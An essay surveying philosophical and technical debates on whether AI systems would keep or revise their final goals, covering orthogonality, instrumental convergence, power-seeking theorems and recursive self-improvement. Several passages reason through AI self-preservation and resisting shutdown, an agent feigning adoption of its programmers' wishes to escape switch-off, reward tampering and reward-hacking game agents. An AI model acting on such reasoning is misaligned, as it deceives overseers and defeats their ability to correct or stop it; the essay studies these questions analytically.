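People seem to change their final goals. Totschnig mentions someone who devotes years to a political cause and then gives it up for her family. If she can do this, a machine might be able to as well.

Defenders of the finality argument reply that a person who seems to change her final goal never had a single one. In their view, evolution and upbringing gave her many competing instincts and loyalties, and a different one became the strongest. A well-programmed machine, they argue, would have only one goal. Totschnig concedes that this explanation of human change is probably true of some people some of the time, but he denies that it explains every case.

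Bostrom then considers whether the ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence. We would think a person mad for wanting to turn the whole world into office supplies, so it seems odd that a superintelligence would want the same thing. He answers that this objection judges the machine by human standards, and that refusing to change a goal might be consistent for a mind built differently, even if it looks obstinate to us.

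Totschnig again grants that the reply has some merit. But the warning against treating machines as people applies to both sides. Human intelligence is the only kind we know well, so we can't easily tell which of its features any intelligent being would share and which are peculiar to us. The tendency to rethink one's purposes could belong in either group. Neither objection settles the question, because each relies on a comparison with people that the other side can reject.

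### What counts as a paperclip

Totschnig thinks a third objection to the finality argument is decisive. The objection is that an agent has to understand its final goal in terms of what it knows about the world, and that knowledge will change as it learns. The finality argument treats the agent's beliefs and its goal as separate, so that learning changes only the beliefs. Existing machines seem to work this way, since engineers could program the same self-driving car to take passengers home safely or to knock over every stop sign in the district. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies the same separation to future machines, holding that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

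*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) applied this to the paperclip maximiser, and Totschnig takes up its question. Suppose the machine has used up all the paper in the world and killed everyone who might have wanted to clip it. Is a bent piece of wire still a paperclip? If the shape is enough, the machine should turn the last forests into more of them. If a paperclip has to be something that could hold paper together, the extra wire is worthless and the machine should have stopped long before. Whether the planet survives therefore depends on how the machine interprets the same instruction.

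Petersen wondered whether engineers could avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes, without mentioning what the objects are for. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on other terms, and ultimately on scientific theories. Scientists define the metre by the distance light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second. If their ideas about light turned out to be confused, a machine would have to decide what its instructions meant. We would have the same trouble with an old order to conserve phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. We could declare the order impossible to carry out, or try to work out what the people who gave it would have asked for if they had known about oxygen. Totschnig compares this to the long dispute over how to interpret a constitution.

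Defenders can answer that the goal is still nominally the same. Bostrom accepts that an AI's worldview might change radically, but hopes the change would leave it with a better understanding of its original goal rather than a hostile one. Totschnig considers this hope misplaced, since nobody can predict how a superhuman mind will see the world. He argues that a machine that decides what its goal means is in effect deciding what its goal is.

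A machine that interprets an ambiguous goal doesn't seem to be choosing a new one. A judge who reads an old statute in a new way has used some discretion, but she hasn't written the law, and she would reject most readings that suited her. Similarly, a machine trying to find the correct meaning of "paperclip" is still trying to follow its instructions, and it would score a proposal to make stamps as low as before.

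The objection is stronger when a goal turns out to refer to nothing. If a machine's only goal is to conserve phlogiston and it discovers that phlogiston doesn't exist, keeping the goal and replacing it both score zero by that goal. The finality argument then gives the machine no reason to prefer either option.

Everitt and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their utility functions assign numbers to sequences of the agent's own actions and the inputs it receives. No scientific revolution can make those inputs meaningless. But such a function is not directly about paperclips or chess. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not stop the chess-playing agent from tampering with the program that reports the state of the game, so that it receives reports of victories it never won. Designers must therefore choose between a goal about the world, which the machine may reinterpret,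 and a goal about its own inputs, which it may satisfy without doing what they wanted.

### Whether a goal has to seem valid

Totschnig considers the other half of his objection indisputable. He argues that a general intelligence would understand the world broadly, including its own history and design, and so would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle justifies it. It would therefore keep the goal its makers gave it only if that goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about where values come from, but Totschnig holds that under any of the main accounts, an AI would probably change its original goal.

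Suppose the paperclip agent has read all of moral philosophy and concluded that nothing justifies its goal, which it owes to a careless engineer. It now considers adopting a goal that it believes is justified. By its utility function, keeping the old goal is still worth 1,000 and adopting the new one is still worth 10, because the calculation doesn't take justification into account. The agent could therefore explain very well why paperclips don't matter and still continue making them.

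The discovery would affect the agent only if some mechanism let its beliefs about a goal's validity change what it pursues. Totschnig infers that a generally intelligent agent would have this mechanism, but knowing what a norm requires is different from being motivated to follow it. An anthropologist can know which foods a religion forbids and eat them anyway. In 2020, Totschnig could describe existing machines as confined to a single domain, such as road traffic. A chatbot can now discuss what makes a goal valid, but that alone is not evidence that it has assessed any goal of its own.

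Designers could build in a mechanism for changing the machine's goal, driven by some set of values. If those values are fixed, they are the machine's real final goal, and the finality argument applies to them rather than to making paperclips, which was only an instrumental goal. If the values can change as well, the machine has no fixed utility function and the argument doesn't apply to it.

Totschnig shows that a rational agent need not judge everything by a fixed utility function, but he does not refute the finality argument for agents that do. He might reply that a machine unable to question its purpose would not be generally intelligent. But if that machine could run a country's railways and banks, it would be just as powerful whether or not we called it generally intelligent.

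This affects Totschnig's two conclusions, that we need not fear a paperclip maximiser and that we can't hope for a superhuman AI that stays under our control. The first is too strong, because his argument doesn't show that an agent with a fixed and terrible goal is impossible. The second is better supported. Guaranteeing permanent loyalty would require excluding every way the machine might revise its goal, and he has described at least one that an appeal to rationality can't exclude.

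### Machines that do not maximise

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist, doubts for more practical reasons that a real AI would fit the finality argument. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a reply to Totschnig, she points out that many AI programs don't maximise anything. In AI planning, a program either achieves a goal or doesn't, so its goal might be to make enough paperclips rather than as many as possible. Such a program doesn't necessarily have a final goal.

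A program that can estimate the utility of its actions may not choose the action with the highest utility. If time is short, it may do better to settle quickly for an action that is good enough. It may prefer a safe, modest result to a risky one with a higher average. Or it may put a rule first and reject any action that breaks it, whatever the reward.

These differences can determine whether an agent keeps its goal. Suppose our agent accepts the first plan it considers that it expects to yield at least 900 paperclips. Under one plan, it keeps its goal and makes 1,000. Under another, it adopts a new goal but leaves enough machinery running to make 950. A maximiser would choose the plan that yields 1,000. Our agent will take whichever plan it considers first, so it might knowingly give up its final goal without breaking its decision rule.

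Dennis adds that even a pure maximiser relies on a model of the world, and that a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world. The agent may therefore choose an action without realising that it will change its utility function. It might install an update that it expects to raise production to 1,100 paperclips, then fail to notice that the update has overwritten its goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they exclude this problem by assuming their agents have full knowledge of what each self-modification will do.

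Dennis concludes that we are likely to build machines that can and will change their utility functions. That is a good reason not to rely on the finality argument in engineering, but it is weaker evidence for full autonomy, because the bad update is an accident. The agent that settles for 950 paperclips knows what it is giving up, but it changes its goal because its rule doesn't forbid the change, without having found anything wrong with the old goal or anything better about the new one.

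Dennis also questions whether full autonomy requires a changeable goal. A machine whose permanent function is the good of humanity might make paperclips until people have enough, then turn to something they need more. She expects that Totschnig would still deny it full autonomy because its overall function never changes, but she thinks many ordinary observers would call it fully autonomous. If people could specify their values accurately, she argues, they might build a machine that was both fully autonomous and friendly.

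By Totschnig's definition, this machine has only directed autonomy, but the example shows that this may tell us little about how it would act. A machine told to produce a particular kind of paperclip has few decisions left to make about its ends. One told to promote the good of humanity has to decide what is good for people, and whose good comes first when they disagree. It might have more say over people's lives than a machine that had freely chosen to collect stamps.

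### Giving up a goal in order to serve it

A rational agent could also change its final goal in order to serve that goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wrote that a self-rewriting machine would alter its utility function only if it could prove the change "useful according to the present utility function". The third step of the finality argument assumes that an agent never changes its final goal for this reason.

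Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a simple counterexample. An agent called Sia has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes her goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. If she insisted on never losing her present goal, she could press only the right button, and after ten presses she would never have pressed the left one. If she lets her goal change, she will alternate between the buttons, starting with the left, and press the left one five times in ten presses.

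Few real choices look like this, and Gallow does find that agents generally tend to preserve their desires. He assumes that we know nothing about what an agent wants and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible ones. Rational choice is then biased towards keeping those desires, but only in the sense that the agent is more likely to choose an option that keeps them than if it picked among its options at random. This is a much weaker claim than that a rational agent would never change its desires.

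Exceptions become easier to find once other agents are involved. Omohundro himself allowed for one: an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show it to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack. A promise can work the same way. Suppose the programmers of a paperclip maximiser are afraid of it and are thinking of switching it off. It has three options, which it scores by paperclips alone:

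| Option | Chance of staying on | Paperclips if it stays on | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its goal openly | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pretend to adopt its programmers' wishes | 30% | 1,000 | 300 |
| Really give their wishes weight in its goal | 90% | 600 | 540 |

The machine does best by rewriting its final goal, even though it will then make fewer paperclips than it could. Behaving well wouldn't be enough, because the programmers would expect it to stop once it no longer feared them. They trust it only because they can inspect the new goal. If they couldn't, the machine would gain nothing from a real change. If their inspection were so poor that pretending to change had more than a 54% chance of success, the machine would do better to pretend.

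This does not contradict the proof by Everitt and colleagues, who assume that the agent's changes to itself do not affect what it will observe. That assumption is reasonable for a chess program playing through a text interface, but not for a machine whose programmers read its code. It would also be reasonable for a machine powerful enough to ignore everyone else, which would have no need to win anyone's trust.

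If our machine became that powerful later, it would judge the future by its new goal, so it would see a return to making only paperclips as a bad outcome. By the finality argument, it would then keep the new goal, which would protect the programmers, provided that the rewrite was genuine and the machine hadn't hidden code to restore the old goal.

But one sensible rewrite can also lead to another that defeats the purpose of the first. Suppose a paperclip maximiser forms an alliance with a machine that values only drawing pins, and both adopt a goal that gives the two products equal weight. They then meet a stronger machine whose goal is to make drawing pins and eliminate paperclips. If they fight it, they expect 200 of each product. If they adopt its goal, they expect 1,000 drawing pins and no paperclips. By their shared goal, fighting is worth half of 200 plus half of 200, which is 200,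 while giving in is worth half of 1,000, which is 500, so they give in. The paperclip maximiser had good reasons for both changes, but its goal now includes eliminating paperclips.

The machine could have prevented this when it first rewrote its goal, by adding a rule against any later change that would reduce the number of paperclips. But its new ally would have had reason to object, because a machine that still protects its old goal might one day use the rule against the new goal.

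## Which goals it would choose

A machine that gave up its final goal would need a new one. Bostrom thinks intelligence would not ensure a good choice, though many people expect a very intelligent machine to choose well because it would understand ethics better than we do. He also thinks we could predict some of the machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal, because the same means are useful for very different goals.

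### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". He calls this the orthogonality thesis ("orthogonal" means at right angles) and pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible agent. On this view, a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond any human's, could devote itself entirely to counting the grains of sand on an island.

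Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends, whether or not the ends are worth pursuing. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. This man would book an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

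Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy they are to build. Engineers might know how to build a superintelligence but not how to give it the goal they wanted. Bostrom expects a machine that only calculates digits of pi to be easier to build than one with human values.

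The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, no moral discovery could by itself change a machine's goals. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate, because a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

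In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version. He claims that a highly intelligent agent could exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent five years to check.

He argues mainly by working out what someone who rejects this claim must believe. Suppose no highly intelligent machine could have the goal of counting sand. Then a society that wanted such a machine would fail to build one even with a million years and enormous resources. Nor could anyone build an oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about the future, because its owner could connect it to a simple program whose goal was to count sand. The program would query the oracle about the result of each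 possible action and choose the best one, so the pair would count sand with the oracle's intelligence.

Armstrong concludes that superintelligent machines are very unlikely to end up with the same few goals, especially since designers who foresaw this would try to prevent it. He is less sure that such machines could have any goal. A commenter on his essay suggested that a machine might need philosophical ability to keep improving beyond some point, and that this ability might lead all machines to the same goal, perhaps by making them avoid arbitrary goals. Armstrong replied that he wanted to show only that such convergence was very unlikely. Another commenter asked why a machine would avoid an arbitrary goal if doing so didn't help it achieve the goal it already had.

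Armstrong expects the range of likely goals to narrow as we learn how developers will build such machines. The most likely goals will then be those the developers wanted or those that result from particular mistakes.

### Moral understanding and moral motivation

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks moral learning may come with general intelligence. Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that Railton suggests learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. Railton points to psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's sensitivity to ethics without damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so he could accept the orthogonality thesis and still think we have little to fear.

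Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals but does not separate it from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and not care about acting on their conclusions.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about machines that learn from human writing. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that a machine need not interpret a careless instruction in the crudest way. It is weaker evidence about the machine's goals, because a machine that understood ethics without caring about it could give the same answer.

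Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which engineers can choose almost any reward and train a system to become excellent at collecting it. Some game-playing programs have found loopholes and moved in circles indefinitely because this scored points, and their skill did not lead them to a more sensible goal. But Dung leaves open whether engineers could use almost any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If the system could learn those tasks only by learning to cooperate with people, for example, its abilities would limit its goals, and Railton would be at least partly right.

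### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis in one sense, but deny that it supports the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
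3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. People who predict superintelligence usually mean general intelligence, the human kind but much more of it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. The argument works only if the prediction and the thesis are both true of the same kind of intelligence, which Müller and Cannon doubt.

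| Kind of intelligence | Would people lose control? | Could it go with any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Doubtful, because the machine could reflect on its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because the machine would stay within its task | Yes |

They try to repair the argument by using general intelligence throughout. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and then act differently. Someone brought up to count sand could decide that it was pointless and stop. An intellect far greater than ours should be able to do the same, so anyone who thinks it could keep any goal at all would have to explain what would prevent it from revising that goal.

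Müller and Cannon then consider whether a machine with only instrumental intelligence could threaten humanity. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it poses no danger because it can't consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that sought electricity, computing power and its own survival in order to play better. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer is already considering what is relevant outside chess. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine would have to think like the general to threaten humanity, and they see no reason why it wouldn't then think about ethics too. They argue that if a Go program can work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, it should also be able to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

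Defenders of the argument could say that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better one by reflecting. Müller and Cannon argue that defenders could then call extinction a "risk" only by their own values. Defenders could also say that a machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon accept that this may be possible, but think it would need a separate argument. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound version of the defenders' argument, although they accept that purely instrumental AI could do a lot of damage if people designed or used it badly.

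### What reflection could change

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, because he can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but he accepts the finality argument and so expects that it would rarely change that goal.

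Häggström also explains why a superintelligent Go program might never conclude that killing everyone is bad. It could consider the statement as easily as we can. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and killing everyone would not affect the number of wins, the statement is false, and intelligent agents avoid false beliefs.

Müller and Cannon would presumably object that this isn't what "bad" means. Häggström takes that possibility seriously, but thinks that ethics would change the machine's behaviour only if three controversial claims were all true:

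- There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but can't rule it out, and he admits his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes a machine can have a stable goal such as making paperclips. Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not save us. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine might replace humanity with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

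Dung questions the link between moral judgement and action. In a 2020 survey he cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. But internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, though the machine would be just as dangerous.

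The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether an agent that can reflect on its goals would change them, and whether the new goals would be more ethical. It depends less on the two meanings of intelligence. Müller and Cannon are right that a machine capable of taking over a country could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. But their evidence about how it would answer comes from people, who have competing desires. A machine with only one goal would have nothing to weigh against it. Reflection might well change the goals of a machine with several conflicting ones, but it might not make the machine more ethical, since people have reasoned their way into terrorism as well as charity work.

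Häggström adds that the risk remains as long as the Tall Order might be false. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if machines won't converge on ethics and zero if they will. Someone who is 40% confident that they will converge should put the overall risk at 0.6 × 10%, or 6%.

He also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. A machine's goal might shift as it reflected and then settle at one of several end points, depending on where it began. Developers couldn't give it just any lasting goal, but they could influence which end point it reached. This seems closest to how people develop.

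### Means that serve almost any goal

Even if we can't tell which final goal a machine would choose, we may be able to predict its instrumental goals. Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom calls a similar idea instrumental convergence. He argues that some instrumental goals would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He gives five examples and notes exceptions.

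| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its final goal | Copies of the agent could continue the work |
| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will work towards the same thing | Others would trust it more if it changed |
| Thinking better | It makes fewer mistakes | It can get reliable expert advice |
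| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it saves |
| More resources | It can do more of almost anything | Strong competitors already hold them |

Even a modest goal can lead a machine to use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32, then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if its goal included no penalty for using resources and it had no better use for them, it would never have a reason to stop.

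Instrumental goals can also make a machine appear friendlier than it is. A machine that calculates digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because they maintain its computers. Bostrom expects that its behaviour would change at once if it found that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity. This applies whether people or the machine itself chose the final goal.

### Counting goals

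Turner, Smith and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), tried to make part of this argument precise. A small decision tree shows the basic idea:

```
Start
 |-- Accept being switched off
 |-- Stay on
      |-- Record the weather
      |-- Prove theorems
      |-- Make stamps
```

Suppose a machine can either be switched off or stay on and do one of three jobs, and it cares only about which of these four outcomes it ends up with. It gives each outcome a different score from 1 to 4, with 4 the best. We don't know which outcome gets which score, so there are 24 possible goals. In 6 of them, being switched off gets the 4, so the machine accepts it. In the other 18, or three-quarters, one of the jobs gets the 4, so the machine stays on, even though it may place no value on survival itself.

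In the general version, which Thorstad explains in detail, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state measures how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

power of s = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now. V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get from s onward, with later rewards discounted by γ. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each outcome in our example has a random value between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such value, while staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three.

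Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers all the options of another under different names, and perhaps more, it has at least as much power for most goals. "Most" here means that if you take any set of beliefs about the agent's rewards and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the state with more options as favour the other. If the agent can't reach either set of options by another route, choosing the larger set also tends to be the best action. Because an agent that is switched off has no further options, most arrangements favour staying on. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

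Turner and colleagues also show that an action can bring more power without being more likely to be the best action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many agents that choose imperfectly, as long as changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power only insofar as they optimise the reward from their training, and a system that picked up an unintended goal may not optimise that reward.

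### Objections to the counting

Thorstad objects that we can't work out which goals a machine is likely to have by counting the possible ones. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of assigning values to these options would rank a crime first, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't give him his values at random. Similarly, developers don't assign a machine's scores at random. If they successfully train it to accept being switched off, adding another hundred jobs to the tree doesn't make it more likely to resist.

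He also shows that the same method can give a reassuring answer. Suppose we replace the single switched-off state in our tree with 12 harmless states that the machine can never leave, in each of which it counts sheep in a slightly different way. Now 12 of the 15 outcomes are harmless, so 80% of the arrangements favour retirement. If we trust the count, the danger is easy to remove. But an intelligent machine might see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case the number of options is a poor guide to what it will do.

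Gallow treats a machine's desires as a random draw. Besides the bias towards keeping its desires, he finds that the machine favours choices that leave less to chance and choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Favouring later choices can even put the machine in danger. Suppose it can take a safe option, after which it has no more choices, or a gamble with a one-in-six chance of destroying it. If it survives the gamble, it faces the same choice again, until it has gambled five times. There are six possible plans, and five of them begin with the gamble, so a machine equally likely to adopt any plan would probably start by risking its existence.

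Even where a bias exists, it may be small. Gallow notes that someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still isn't likely to say either.

An agent can also find power useful without pursuing it. Gallow would find a billion pounds useful but doesn't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time. Thorstad adds that an agent can pursue something without being willing to do anything to get it. He wants to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without necessarily trying to destroy all their competitors. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic problem that the argument depends on what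 it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether existing accounts of promotion support the frightening conclusions.

These objections weaken the claim that a superintelligence would probably disempower humanity whatever its goal, but they don't show that it would be safe. Thorstad expects that even imperfect moral learning would lead a superintelligence to conclude that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity. But Dung's distinction applies here too, since the machine would have to care about that conclusion as well as reach it. His bank example works because he already values other people's welfare. Whether a machine would value it too depends on its training and on whether it later changed the values it learned.

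### If the final goal can change

Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis would still hold if machines could change their final goals, because it is about which agents could exist, not how their goals develop. But in that case, a machine's goal at launch would be a poor guide to its behaviour ten years later.

Whether a machine had reason to preserve itself would depend on how it regarded its future goals. Suppose a machine cares only about the weather record but expects to lose interest next year and start making stamps. It has little reason to protect itself after that, and might prefer to spend all its money on weather satellites now. It wouldn't necessarily seek lasting power.

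By contrast, a machine that was still looking for the right goal, and wanted to serve whichever one it eventually judged best, would value means that suited many goals, much as a student might save money before deciding on a career. In our decision tree, the calculation of power would describe the machine's own uncertainty instead of ours. If it thought every arrangement of values equally likely, staying on would be worth 3/4 to it and being switched off 1/2. Thorstad's objection to counting would be weaker, because the machine wouldn't know what it was going to value. But it might already think some goals much more likely to be right than others, and it might accept limits on how it kept its options open, such as never deceiving anyone.

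This gives even a machine that sincerely wanted to discover what was right a reason to resist being switched off before it had finished.

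## Self-improvement and what it does to goals

Bostrom listed better thinking among the means that serve almost any final goal. A machine that could program could pursue it directly, by rewriting itself or building a more capable successor. If each version were better than the last at making the next one, the result would be recursive self-improvement. The goal could also change with each new version, whether or not anyone intended it.

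### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument at least twice. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that people would put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the better-known version of 1965, which has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
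2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is plausible, because the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who designed it and should be able to find an improvement they missed. The fourth step doesn't follow, because the second improvement might be smaller than the first or take longer to find. Similarly, the first person to proofread a book catches most of the errors, and later readers catch fewer, however skilled they are. Yudkowsky recast Good's claim as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", or how much new ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

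Good also saw that the outcome would depend on the machines' goals. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

### A model of the loop

Suppose an AI system takes 12 months to double its ability, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second takes 8.4 months and the third about 5.9. The times shrink so quickly that their sum never passes a fixed limit:

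12 + 8.4 + 5.88 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

All the doublings, however many there are, would fit within 40 months. If the factor is 1, ability doubles every year, which is steady exponential growth. If it is more than 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

| Factor | First doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
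| 0.7 | 12 months | 5.9 months | 0.5 months | 39 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 17 months | 62 months | 26 years |

No real machine could keep up this pace for twenty doublings. At a factor of 0.7, the twentieth would take about ten hours, far less than companies need to train a large model. But ten doublings would make the system about a thousand times as capable as it was at the start.

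### What sets the factor

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what it would take for AI progress to accelerate. It measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

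The quantity that matters is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Let E be the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency is 1% higher, with the number of researchers and the supply of computing power held fixed. If E is constant, the factor in our model, applied to efficiency, is 2^(1−E). An E of 1 gives a factor of 1, and a factor of 0.7 requires an E of about 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues break E down as follows:

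E = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on ability × effect of ability on research)

The direct effect reflects whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. The part in brackets is the feedback loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms produce a more capable AI, and that AI finds better algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.4 and the effects in the loop are 0.5 and 0.8. E is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.8 rose to 1.4, E would be 1.1 and each doubling would take less time than the last. Because the two effects in the loop are multiplied, a low value for either can stop the acceleration.

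In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. An AI loop would have to make up the difference. The loop could be weaker if AI helped with only some parts of research, or if it ran short of good training data or of computing power to test its ideas. Some of the remaining improvements are also small. For example, software that already gets half the possible speed out of a chip can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

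Work that takes a fixed time is another obstacle. If researchers spend six months designing a model and six months running experiments, and an AI makes the design work ten times faster, the project still takes 6.6 months. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that it already applies at Anthropic, where people reviewing code have become the bottleneck.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples, to capture the common complaint that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. A test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives some idea of what harder improvements cost. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1% gain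 had taken about 16 hours of human work, at a cost of roughly $2,500, and that most of the time had gone into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000, but their contributions were small. METR considers the cost estimate very uncertain, and later gains may well cost more than the average, whether people or AI models make them.

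Other feedback loops speed up AI development. A more capable system earns more money, which buys more chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues show that such a loop could sustain an acceleration even if algorithms did not improve, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. An AI might rapidly become better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result in minutes, without becoming much better at work whose results are hard to judge. This would be less alarming for politics than Good's intelligence explosion, since a system could transform its own software while remaining a mediocre negotiator. The acceleration might not stay narrow, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such a system, while trying to raise its score, could discover a far more efficient way of learning and then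 use it everywhere.

### Where the loop stood in September 2026

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' accounts of their own work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

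None of the work had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Mint adds that the index is a prototype, which Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders cannot easily check those records. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If Claude took over tasks that had never delayed anyone, the percentage would rise but the next model would arrive no sooner.

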